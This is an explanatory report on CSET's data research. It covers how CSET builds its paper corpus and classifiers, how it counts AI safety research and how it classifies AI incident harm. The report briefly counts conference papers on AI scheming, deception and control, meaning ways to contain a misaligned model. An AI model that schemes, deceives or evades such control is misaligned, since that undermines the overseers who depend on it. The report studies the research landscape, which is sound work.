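# CSET's data research on AI safety, AI harm and Chinese AGI work, 2023–2025

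## CSET, its Observatory and the data behind them

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. It studies how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security. Between 2023 and 2025, its researchers counted papers on trustworthy and safe AI, developed a scheme for classifying the harm that AI systems cause, and examined Chinese research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities. The paper counts depend on one large database of scholarly articles, whose limited coverage of Chinese journals affects any conclusions CSET draws from it about China.

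Georgetown opened CSET in early 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a funder that lists risks from advanced AI among its causes. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organization of the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy later agreed to give another $42 million, which CSET said brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown have also supported CSET.

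Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that better advice could reduce the risks from AI. It also worried that a center devoted to AI and security might draw regulators in too early. Given these views, it presumably cares whether AI safety research looks neglected. That is a good reason to look closely at how CSET produces its counts, though it isn't evidence that they are biased.

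### The Observatory

CSET launched the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), its free public platform for data tools, in September 2022. CSET argued in *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory* that information on science and technology is plentiful, but that even large, rich organizations may lack the engineering to collect, clean and link it. ETO would do that work once for everyone.

Three of its tools matter here. The Map of Science displays groups of related papers and lets users filter them by subject, growth or country; ETO's *Documentation* for the Map dates the CSET prototype to October 6, 2021 and the ETO version to October 19, 2022. ETO added the Research Almanac, which gives totals, growth and leading countries and organizations for a research topic, on May 19, 2023. Scout, which collects, tags and summarizes Chinese-language writing on science and technology for English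 readers, followed on September 20, 2023. (ETO also runs AGORA, an archive of AI laws and other governance documents.)

### How CSET builds the Merged Academic Corpus

The Map and the Almanac use the Merged Academic Corpus, CSET's deduplicated database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. Commercial licenses prevent CSET from releasing the corpus, so outsiders have to rely on ETO's *Documentation* to judge it.

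The records come from The Lens (a commercial database), the preprint server arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, a very broad free index run by a nonprofit. Software collects new records every week and merges duplicates, since many articles arrive more than once. It strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts, then treats two records as the same article if they match on any two of title, abstract, list of references and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign), or on one of these plus the year or the authors' last names. To catch near-copies, it also condenses each title and abstract into a short fingerprint, a "simhash", and merges records from the same year whose fingerprints differ in at most two places. CSET chose these rules by testing variants on pairs of records that people had already judged. The rules work less well when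 a record has little metadata, or when one source has a paper's title in Chinese and another has it in English.

CSET identifies where a paper comes from by running each author's stated affiliation through a model that maps different spellings to one organization. Where possible, the model attaches an identifier from ROR, a registry of research organizations, and ROR supplies the country. Otherwise the model assigns the country itself. But 21 percent of articles have no author data, and 28 percent of the distinct organizations have no country. CSET also counts branches separately from their parent organizations, so Google Research and Google Cloud Services are two organizations, which can lower a company's place in a ranking.

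CSET has used this matching only since October 2025. Before that, it mostly used affiliations that its suppliers had cleaned. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the new method added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and 3 million organization affiliations. It also corrected wrong affiliations, which lowered some publication counts. In the same update, CSET removed Web of Science, a subscription index owned by Clarivate, and lost roughly 7 percent of the publications in its data. ETO found the loss fairly even across regions and fields, with no notable effect on aggregate figures. CSET also changed its model for assigning research fields. A number taken from an ETO tool in 2024 can therefore differ from one taken in 2026 for the same topic and year.

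### Finding the AI papers

Nothing in a typical article record marks it as AI research, so CSET uses a classifier, a trained model that labels an article as belonging to a topic or not. Its training material comes from arXiv, where authors choose subject labels for their papers and volunteer editors correct them. CSET trained SPECTER, a language model made for scientific documents, to predict those labels from titles and abstracts. It then ran the result over the rest of the corpus, or at least over articles from 2010 onward with an English title or abstract. The current version uses separate models for AI, computer vision, natural language processing and robotics, and a paper accepted by any of them gets the AI tag. (AI safety has its own classifier.)

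In *Identifying AI Research* (2023), Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham tested the classifier then in use on 234,353 arXiv papers held back from training, 37,136 of them about AI. Precision, the share of papers labelled as AI that were about AI, was 89 percent. Recall, the share of AI papers that were labelled as AI, was 87 percent. The classifier found about 32,300 of the AI papers, missed about 4,800, and wrongly labelled some 4,000 other papers as AI.

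That score is good, but it applies only to arXiv papers. Most of the corpus has no expert labels, so CSET could not calculate precision or recall for it. On papers from 13 leading AI conferences, recall fell to 81 percent, even though the training data included many of those papers. Some of the misses look defensible. One was a study of the Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, from a listed conference about the web.

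The more awkward finding of July 2023 concerns the choice of method. Schoeberl and colleagues took 72.6 million publications from 2010 onward, each with at least one citation to or from another, and looked for AI papers in four ways:

- a search for 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords;
- "fields of study", which compares a paper's text with descriptions of academic fields drawn largely from Wikipedia;
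- the arXiv classifier;
- the Map of Science, taking every paper in a group where most papers looked like AI.

| Method | AI papers found | With a Chinese affiliation | With a US affiliation | Recall on conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 44% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 81% |
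| Map of Science | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 76% |

Together, the four methods picked out 5 million papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000, or 12 percent. The American share hardly changes from one method to another, while the Chinese share varies by nine percentage points, so the choice of method can considerably shift the apparent balance between the two countries. In CSET's earlier *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) similarly found that a simple model of national competition in AI depended strongly on the definition and the datasets.

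Schoeberl and colleagues recommended the arXiv classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese text. The English recommendation seems sound. The classifier's lead on the conference papers is partly due to its training data, but it also did better on held-out arXiv papers, with 87 percent recall, against 62 percent for keywords across arXiv. The Chinese recommendation is weaker because, as they acknowledged, they had not tested the Chinese keywords on Chinese-language papers.

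### From papers to research clusters

To find out which lines of work make up the total a tag gives, CSET sorts the corpus into research clusters. An algorithm groups papers into a cluster when they cite each other and, in the current version, have similar text. ETO's *Documentation* of the cluster dataset describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The software builds a network of articles. Citations supply some of the links. For the others, a multilingual model turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and the software links articles whose numbers are similar.
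2. It sets aside articles that carry little information about where they belong. An article stays if it is more than four years old and cites at least ten others, or if it is more than 1,000 days old, cites at least one article and has at least one citation itself.
3. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, looks for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity is high when far more links fall inside the groups than chance would produce.
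4. Because the algorithm has a random element, CSET runs it five times. It discards any citation link whose two articles land in the same cluster in fewer than three of the five runs, and then runs the algorithm again on what remains.
5. The software dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 articles. It moves their members, and the articles set aside earlier, to whichever remaining cluster each has the strongest connection with.

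New papers join existing clusters about once a month, but the clusters stay fixed until CSET rebuilds the whole set. Papers less than 1,000 days old play no part in defining clusters, so in the set that CSET built in 2025, nearly everything from 2023 onward had to fit into groups that older papers had formed. This is a handicap for a young and fast-growing subject. More generally, Vu and Koch (2025), in *Clustering scientific publications*, tested Leiden and related methods on a real citation network and cautioned that they may perform worse on real-world data.

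The software then labels each cluster. It finds the three most common disciplines and the three most common fields among the cluster's articles from the past ten years, extracts five key phrases from titles and abstracts, and calculates the share of articles from the past five years that carry tags such as AI. Filtering the Map for AI returns every cluster where that share is at least 10 percent, so most papers in an "AI cluster" may be unrelated to AI. Until April 2026, a cluster had only a number and a list of key concepts to identify it. Google's Gemini model now writes a title and a one-sentence summary for each cluster, based on the fields, the key phrases and the titles of ten core papers. CSET runs a second prompt over the output and checks a subset by hand for invented content.

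The map shows each cluster as a dot, and dots with more connections between them generally sit closer together. Showing exactly how strongly each cluster connects with all the others would require thousands of dimensions, one per cluster. CSET uses a layout program to reduce these to two, produces several candidate maps, and keeps the one that differs least from the rest. The result is an approximation, so neighboring dots are probably related, but the distance between them is not a reliable measure of how strongly they are connected.

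### The rebuilt map

In July 2023 the Map showed more than 120,000 clusters, based only on citations. By December 2023, after a change of data sources, it had over 85,000 (CSET, 2023). The rebuilt Map of December 15, 2025 has nearly 92,000 and is the first version to use text similarity as well as citations. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that text similarity was added because citation-only clusters sometimes grouped papers on very different subjects when one cited another.

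These numbers rose and fell because of changes in sources and methods, so the changes don't indicate how much research exists. The old clusters also have no one-to-one successors, so a reader can't check a CSET result from 2023, such as the 18 clusters its researchers identified with trustworthy AI, by looking up the same clusters on today's Map. Checking became easier in one respect in July 2026, when ETO published a dataset of the current clusters that anyone can download.

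### What the corpus leaves out

The data don't include unpublished research. ETO mentions military and commercial work in particular, and says it can't know how much there is. The data also lack some recent research, because suppliers take time to add papers and their metadata. As a rule of thumb, ETO says the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so an apparent dip at the end of a graph usually deserves suspicion.

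The gap in Chinese coverage is harder to correct for. In mid-2023 the corpus still included the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the largest Chinese portal for academic publications. That December, ETO announced in *Introducing latest Map of Science enhancements* that CSET could no longer integrate CNKI data. The Map still included more than 16 million publications with Chinese affiliations, but it had lost many Chinese-language ones.

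ETO did not explain why it lost the Chinese journals. Earlier that year, CNKI had cut foreign users off from some databases, apparently on the orders of Chinese security services, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). The article cited an estimate that CNKI holds over 90 percent of scholarly work published in China. University of California libraries regained access to the suspended databases in spring 2024, but a library's right to read articles differs from a license to process them in bulk, and ETO still describes the lost journals as inaccessible.

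OpenAlex does not fill the gap. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) examined why the index showed China's output of supposedly English-language papers catching up with America's by 2011 and then collapsing until 2016. The cause was CNKI, which supplied some 60 to 70 percent of the Chinese papers in the index between 2003 and 2011 but almost none by 2016. The researchers checked a sample of CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labelled as English and found that 99 percent were in Chinese.

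CSET applies its own language detection and draws on other sources, so the distortion may not fully carry over to its data. But a graph of Chinese research that begins before 2016 could still show some of it. From 2016 onward, OpenAlex's count of English-language papers from China closely matches those of Web of Science and Scopus, the main commercial indexes, so recent figures are more reliable for these papers. They are a much weaker guide to work that appears only in Chinese journals.

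## Counting research on trustworthy and safe AI

Anyone counting research on making AI safe must first decide which papers belong, because no journal or subject code identifies them. In 2023, CSET and ETO tried three methods: keywords, research clusters and a purpose-built classifier.

### Keywords

Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, searched AI research for terms used by policymakers. They took 13 terms, including safety, bias, privacy and reliability, from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They left out NIST's "valid" and "accurate", which are common throughout AI research, and added "trust". Of 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, 322,209 (14 percent) had at least one of the terms in the title or abstract. The number of such papers had grown faster than AI research as a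 whole since 2016.

To find out whether researchers and policymakers mean different things by the same terms, Probasco and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each of 13 terms, 650 papers in all.

Roughly half of the "safety" papers used the word as NIST does, for AI systems that don't endanger people or property. The other half used AI to make something else safer, for instance by checking whether workers are wearing helmets. Only about a third of the "security" papers were about securing AI itself. About half applied AI to security problems, and another eight mentioned security only in passing (one paper on monitoring crops brought up food security). In nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers, the word meant a technical quantity, such as the "weights and biases" inside a model or the "inductive bias" that lets an algorithm generalize from its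 data. The remaining third dealt with racial or gender bias. The study's summary describes the two uses of "bias" as evenly split, which doesn't match the review. Most of the "privacy" and "fairness" papers used those words in NIST's sense.

The 14 percent therefore measures vocabulary. The proportions from the hand review can't be used to correct it, because the most cited papers of a single year aren't a random sample, and Probasco and colleagues don't present them as one. They also looked at the calls for papers of 11 leading AI conferences. Reliability, the most common term in the papers, appeared in none of the calls, while privacy appeared in eight by 2023. Authors seem to mention reliability mostly as a virtue of the methods they propose, whereas they study privacy as a topic in itself.

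### Clusters

CSET had already used its research clusters to study AI safety in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022). That report covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be. A month after the keyword study, Toney and Probasco (2023) combined keywords and clusters in *Who Cares About Trust?* by selecting the 18 clusters in which at least 25 percent of the papers contained one of the 13 keywords.

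The explainable machine learning cluster had the highest concentration, at 52 percent. Other clusters covered adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), algorithmic fairness, gender bias in language models, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. From about 2017 to 2021, the share of papers using one of the keywords rose in three fast-growing clusters, from 25 to 57 percent for adversarial attacks, from 24 to 45 percent for federated learning, and from 42 to 63 percent for explainable AI.

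Toney and Probasco then counted how many clusters contained at least one AI paper with each term. Reliability appeared in 15,103 clusters, safety in 9,120 and robustness in 8,758, compared with 958 for fairness and 608 for accountability. This fits the pattern in the conference calls. Researchers study fairness as a topic of its own, but they apply reliability as a standard across AI research.

Toney and Probasco also claim that clusters are better than keyword searches at finding related research. The claim has some merit, because a cluster includes relevant papers that never use a NIST term. It also leaves out the papers on detecting helmets, because they mostly cite other work on construction sites. When Toney and Probasco read the titles of each cluster's core papers, they judged all of them relevant to trustworthy AI.

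But CSET still selected the clusters by keyword, so relevant research that uses other words can't reach 25 percent. None of the 18 clusters is about reward learning, which was one of CSET's three areas of AI safety the year before. The method also misses work that is spread thinly across clusters, so the most widespread concerns are the hardest to find. No one measured precision or recall on a random sample of papers, which would be needed to support a claim of better performance.

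Three of the 18 clusters also deal with attempts to fool face or iris scanners, for example by blending two people's photographs into one. Toney and Probasco classify these under adversarial attacks, which is defensible, since a face recognition system that accepts a fake has failed as an AI system. Yet much of this work uses AI to secure doors or border gates, the same ambiguity that made "security" a poor keyword. The clusters are useful for finding relevant papers, but I wouldn't use them to count all the research in the field.

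ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, a follow-up with the same title, found that the 18 clusters contained 29,858 articles from the previous five years, close to the roughly 30,000 that the Research Almanac then listed as AI safety research. The match is largely a coincidence, since at least four of the clusters are about protecting private data, which the Almanac's definition of safety mostly excludes.

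### The Almanac's AI safety classifier

For the Almanac, ETO defined AI safety research and then trained a classifier to identify it. The definition covers research meant to ensure that AI systems do what their makers intend in real-world conditions, with minimal harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, monitoring, testing, and AI systems that work well alongside people.

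ETO's definition excludes research that uses AI to make other things safer, which addresses the helmet problem. It also excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning. Most public policy research is unlikely to qualify because it tends to shape incentives instead of the systems themselves. Arguments about what fairness ought to mean don't count, but a method for building a particular idea of fairness into a system does. ETO calls the definition broad by design and warns that someone who worries mainly about long-term risks may have a different body of research in mind.

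ETO staff applied the definition by hand to the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these, and the labels matched 75 percent of the time. Since 2,806 examples are few for training a model, ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 labelling rules, each a rough test of whether an article is about safety. Sixty-nine rules look for keywords, text patterns or publication dates, and 14 check which group of similar articles an article falls into. On average, about five rules gave a result for each article. Software combined these results into provisional labels, and ETO trained the final model on those.

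Some of the growth that the Almanac reports could come from the date rules, if they make recent articles more likely to get a safety label. ETO doesn't say how much the rules affect the labels.

On a validation set of articles held back for testing, the classifier had a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent. That precision doesn't imply that about 27 percent of the articles in the Almanac's total are mistakes, as the calculation below, which is not ETO's, shows.

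1. Precision and recall combine into a single score, F1, which is 76.3 percent for safety articles. ETO also gives a "macro-averaged" F1 of 82.5 percent, the plain average of the scores for safety and non-safety articles. The non-safety score must therefore be 2 × 82.5 − 76.3 = 88.7 percent.
2. Let *s* be the share of the validation set that is really about safety. The classifier finds 0.798*s* and misses 0.202*s*. At 73.1 percent precision, it also wrongly labels 0.294*s*, and it correctly rejects the remaining 1 − 1.294*s*.
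3. The non-safety F1 is then 2(1 − 1.294*s*) / [2(1 − 1.294*s*) + 0.496*s*]. Setting this to 0.887 gives *s* ≈ 0.31.

About 31 percent of the validation set was safety research, while the classifier finds only about 2 percent among all AI articles. In a validation set of 1,000 articles, it would wrongly label 91 of the 691 non-safety articles as safety research, or 13 percent. If it made mistakes at that rate across the corpus, it would label at least 13 percent of all AI articles as safety research, not 2 percent. The test articles must have been unusually hard to tell apart, which makes sense because ETO drew some of them from conferences and workshops close to the subject.

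The precision of the Almanac's total is therefore unknown. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 percent of ordinary AI papers, about half of the 2 percent counted as safety research would be mislabelled. The 75 percent agreement between people also looks weaker when compared with chance. If 31 percent of the double-labelled articles were about safety, two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 57 percent of the time.

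### The 2 percent finding

In 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Annual output had grown by 315 percent, but safety made up only 2 percent of AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covered 2018–2023 and found about 45,000 articles, with growth of 312 percent. Safety's share was again about 2 percent, as AI research as a whole was also growing.

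ETO refreshed the Almanac in 2026 with data for 2019–2024. The current AI safety page lists 11,829 articles from the United States, or 21 percent, which implies a total of about 56,000. The same calculation for AI as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles. Safety's share is now closer to 3 percent, so the familiar 2 percent figure is out of date, though the underlying data have also changed.

| | 2024 release | 2025 release | Current Almanac |
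|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000* |
| Share of AI research | 2% | 2% | 3%* |
| Articles with US authors | 12,000* | 13,500* | 11,829 |
| US share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| US share of most cited tenth | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of most cited tenth | 20% | 18% | 16% |

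*Calculated from ETO's rounded figures.

Whether 2 or 3 percent is a "drop in the bucket" depends on which research is counted in the total. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, roughly a tenth of English-language AI research applies AI to medicine. Few people would expect a paper on reading X-rays to be about AI safety, so a low share of all AI research doesn't by itself show that those who build the most capable systems neglect safety.

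### Has the American share fallen?

According to the published figures, the United States' share of AI safety research fell by nearly half in two releases, but much of that drop can't be real.

The fall from 13,500 American articles to 11,829 probably comes from CSET's October 2025 change in how it matches authors to organizations, which lowered some counts. The last two windows share five of their six years, so a real fall of that size would mean that American researchers published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. In the current data, their output rose by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. If the American total had merely stayed at 13,500, the American share would now be 24 percent, so changed data account for at least three of the nine points lost since the 2025 release.

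Country shares are also hard to interpret because ETO's total includes articles with no country attached, which lowers every country's share. Between the first two releases, the total rose by about 15,000 articles, but the American count rose by only about 1,500. The United States had 40 percent of the field, so it is unlikely to have supplied only a tenth of the growth. More probably, many of the added articles had no country attached. In the current data, the ten leading countries together account for at most 56 percent of safety articles, even if joint papers count once for each country. Smaller countries presumably wrote some of the remaining 44 percent, but probably not all of it.

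The ranking of organizations has also shifted suspiciously. Google was among the three biggest producers in the 2025 release, but no company is in the top six of the current list.

China does seem to be catching up. In the current data, its output of safety articles grew by 365 percent from 2019 to 2024. If both countries grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 1,500 articles to China's 460 in 2019, and about 2,500 to China's 2,100 in 2024. Even so, China has 25 percent of all AI articles but only 12 percent of those on safety, while the United States has 14 percent of all AI articles and 21 percent of those on safety. Missing country data should affect both comparisons in much the same way, so this contrast is more reliable than any of the trends, at least for work published in English.

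### Counts at the leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a very different figure. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3 percent in 2026 (999 papers), with the sharpest jump between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS, but this probably makes little difference because the three conferences have similar shares.

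The gap between 8.3 percent and ETO's 2 percent comes mostly from the dates, because ETO pools six years, most of them before the jump. From 2019 to 2024, 585 of the 31,566 conference papers were safety papers, or 1.9 percent, below the 3 percent that the current Almanac implies for those years. The conference count uses a narrower definition, centered on misalignment and the most advanced models, and puts fairness, reliability and much of explainability in separate classes. It also covers only papers accepted by three selective conferences, whereas ETO's corpus includes preprints and minor journals.

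Other counts also depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similarly narrow definition and found that safety's share of papers at ten conferences rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a definition that includes robustness more generally. Of 1,882 papers they had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro found that only 27 percent met the narrow definition. The definition also affects how fast the field appears to grow. *Brainrot* (2026), which examined research on generative AI at leading conferences, put safety at about 9 percent of papers in 2022 and 12 percent in 2025, a rise of a third. In the LessWrong count, the share grew sixfold over the same three years, from 1.0 to 6.1 percent.

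Even the narrow counts include few papers on the dangers people often have in mind when they call safety neglected. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong count, 657 are about interpretability, 34 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, meaning ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. A count of main-conference papers misses much of the work on these dangers, which appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts.

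## Classifying harm from AI incidents

To study how AI systems harm people, CSET used the AI Incident Database, a public archive of events in which AI reportedly caused harm or nearly did. The archive opened in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and most reports are news articles. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the archive independently of CSET, although Heather Frase, who co-wrote CSET's scheme for classifying harm, also served on the nonprofit's board.

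### What counts as AI harm

CSET published its AI Harm Framework in July 2023. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements before anything counts as AI harm:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company, a building or the natural environment;
2. harm that this entity suffered or could reasonably have suffered;
3. a direct link between the harm and the AI's behavior;
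4. an AI system.

The link between an AI system and a harm is direct if the harm would not have happened had the AI been absent or behaved differently. The AI needn't be the only cause, and it needn't malfunction, so deliberate misuse counts. A driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 doesn't qualify, because the crash happened after staff failed to deploy the brakes following a maintenance check.

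Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible and intangible. Other people can observe and verify tangible harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property. Intangible harm, such as discrimination, a loss of privacy or psychological distress, may have visible consequences but usually can't be observed directly. They separate the two because CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish soccer club's automated camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience for the fans, while others would call it emotional distress.

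The framework also separates harm events, in which harm occurred, from harm issues, in which it did not but reasonably could have. In an article for policymakers, CSET divided potential harm into three types. Harm is "probable" when a system already in use puts identifiable people or things at risk, and "implied" when there is only indirect evidence of a risk. In one example of implied harm, researchers found that a model they trained on common X-ray datasets underdiagnosed some groups of patients, but they didn't test the systems that hospitals use. Harm is "speculative" if it depends on AI or conditions that don't yet exist.

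### Adapting the framework

Hoffmann and Frase deliberately left much of their framework undefined, including the term AI itself. To use it, an organization first studies its data and decides what it wants to learn. It then defines the elements and categories, adds or removes parts of the structure, and writes down its choices with examples of borderline cases. Finally, it tries the result on some incidents and revises it. CSET's own version for the AI Incident Database is one example of these choices.

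| | General framework | CSET's version for the database |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Users supply a definition | Machine learning and other contemporary techniques, but not rule-based or statistical algorithms |
| Tangible harm | Suggested categories | Injury (even scraped skin), financial loss and physical damage |
| Intangible harm | An open list | Detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms |
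| Harm that may occur | Harm issues | Near misses as a separate level for tangible harm; no split between events and issues for intangible harm |
| Entity | Any person, place or thing | Potentially identifiable for tangible harm; for intangible harm, a describable group is enough |

A self-driving car that runs a red light illustrates the levels of tangible harm. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the intersection is empty, it is a harm issue.

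The definition of AI has the largest effect on which incidents count as AI harm. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that included a multiplier for race and understated the risk to Black patients. The formula probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people, but CSET does not count this as AI harm because the formula isn't AI. Anyone studying automated decisions in general would need a broader definition.

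### Annotating the database

CSET applied this taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. Some results may not have reached the public site, which had CSET classifications for 214 incidents in 2024.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show results for all annotated incidents and, separately, for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. Adding up the sectors gives 268 entries for all incidents and 174 for those that meet the definition. One incident can belong to several sectors, but the totals suggest that about a third of the incidents don't meet the definition. The proportion excluded varies by sector, with education dropping from 15 entries to 6 and law enforcement only from 16 to 14.

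The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how the coding works. An Uber test car struck her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* page displays only two entries from CSET's annotation, the date and a "no" for intangible harm. The other entries below apply the field definitions in the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* to the reported facts and are not CSET's.

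| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 18, 2018; not estimated | CSET's published entry |
| Sector | Transportation and storage | Uber was developing a self-driving car |
| Domain with physical objects | Yes | The software controlled a vehicle |
| Deployed or sold to users | No | Uber was still testing the car |
| Developer's test in operational conditions | Yes | The test took place on a public road |
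| Tangible harm | Occurred | One death; deaths don't also count as injuries |
| AI system involved | Yes | The software detected and classified objects |
| Direct link to the harm | Yes | The software recognized the pedestrian too late |
| Identifiable entity | Yes | Elaine Herzberg |
| AI tangible harm level | Harm event | All four elements are present |
| Special interest intangible harm | No | CSET's published entry |
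| Designed to do harm | No | The death was unintended |
| Autonomy | Level 2 | A safety driver could override the car |

Hoffmann and Frase also use this crash as an example of AI harm, so the main result isn't in doubt, but some fields are harder to fill in than they look. According to police, the safety driver was streaming a television show until about the time of the crash. The field definition for level 2 requires only that a person *can* observe and override the system, but the text beside CSET's charts describes a person actively observing it. By that description, the car was arguably at level 1, with no human oversight. The definition for a developer's test in operational conditions also includes an instruction to answer "yes" if conditions were *controlled*, which looks like a copying error.

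The cause is open to interpretation too. In *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, Beene and Levin (2019) reported from investigators' documents that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers. That could be a failure of the AI or an omission by its engineers. CSET would code the incident the same way in either case, because its coding depends on whether the system's behavior led to the death, not on who was to blame.

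### Uncertain and disputed incidents

Other incidents have no clear boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process, and the harm has no obvious end, since many children went into foster care. Editors also had to decide whether this was one incident or thousands. Some incidents may harm society without clearly harming any particular person. For example, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result.

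Some facts are missing because companies don't disclose them, and others because nobody can recover them, for instance when logs no longer exist. It may be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI. CSET's annotators could answer "maybe" in several fields. Another taxonomy used on the database, Goals, Methods, and Failures, goes further by marking each suspected technical cause as known or potential.

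Paeth and colleagues also report that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among CSET's annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. They don't say how often the annotators agreed. ETO did publish an agreement rate, 75 percent, for its labels of AI safety papers.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules for disputed events. Editors record public allegations without ruling on them. They write "allegedly" or "reportedly" where facts remain in dispute, and keep such wording after a settlement in which nobody admits wrongdoing. If later reporting undermines a central claim, such as the claim that a video was a deepfake, they revise the record and may reclassify or remove it.

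### Why incident counts are not rates

Counts from this database cannot show how often AI causes harm, because it does not record how much AI is used, for example in miles driven or decisions made. The counts are also unreliable, since one entry may cover a single crash or harm to thousands of families. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harm inside private organizations. In March 2023, more than 99 percent of the reports were in English.

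Trends in the number of recorded incidents are also weak evidence of how safe AI systems are. The database grew from about 540 incidents in June 2023 to more than 1,200 by October 2025. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, took this rise as a sign that current precautions may be falling short. That may be right, but wider use of AI, more press interest or more work by volunteers could each produce the same rise even if AI systems were becoming safer.

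### Better incident reports

CSET's answer to the patchy data was to propose an official reporting system. Lee Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommended combining three kinds of report:

- mandatory reports, which the law would require from certain organizations for certain incidents;
- voluntary reports from organizations and professionals about incidents that the law doesn't cover;
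- citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

All three would go to an independent outside body and follow a shared federal standard, which agencies could adapt. Lee Dixon and Frase also wanted an independent board to investigate major incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport accidents, and suggested that AI systems might carry something like a flight recorder.

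Lee Dixon and Frase base their case on experience in other sectors. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents, and states adopted a common list of serious events in different ways, which made the data hard to combine. In cybersecurity, the US government had moved from voluntary standards toward legal duties, including a 72-hour deadline for operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents. These comparisons are good evidence for a common format, but they are less help in deciding which AI incidents companies should have to report, a question Lee Dixon and Frase left for later.

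In a 2025 follow-up, CSET listed what a mandatory report should contain: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the circumstances. CSET intended the list to guide voluntary and citizen reports too. Technical data would be the largest gain over press coverage, which rarely describes the system in detail. But Paeth and colleagues warn that some information will be missing even under mandatory reporting, because developers don't always have it either. Even with better reports, calculating incident rates would require figures on how much people use each system.

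Two state laws require some reporting from developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline, and New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both laws are much narrower than CSET's proposal and would not cover a crash like Uber's. Their different deadlines are a small example of the inconsistency that Lee Dixon and Frase expected from state rules.

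### Six mechanisms of harm

While annotating incidents, CSET's researchers noticed recurring patterns in how the use of AI systems led to harm. Hoffmann's 2025 report uses these patterns to define six mechanisms of harm, three intentional and three unintentional.

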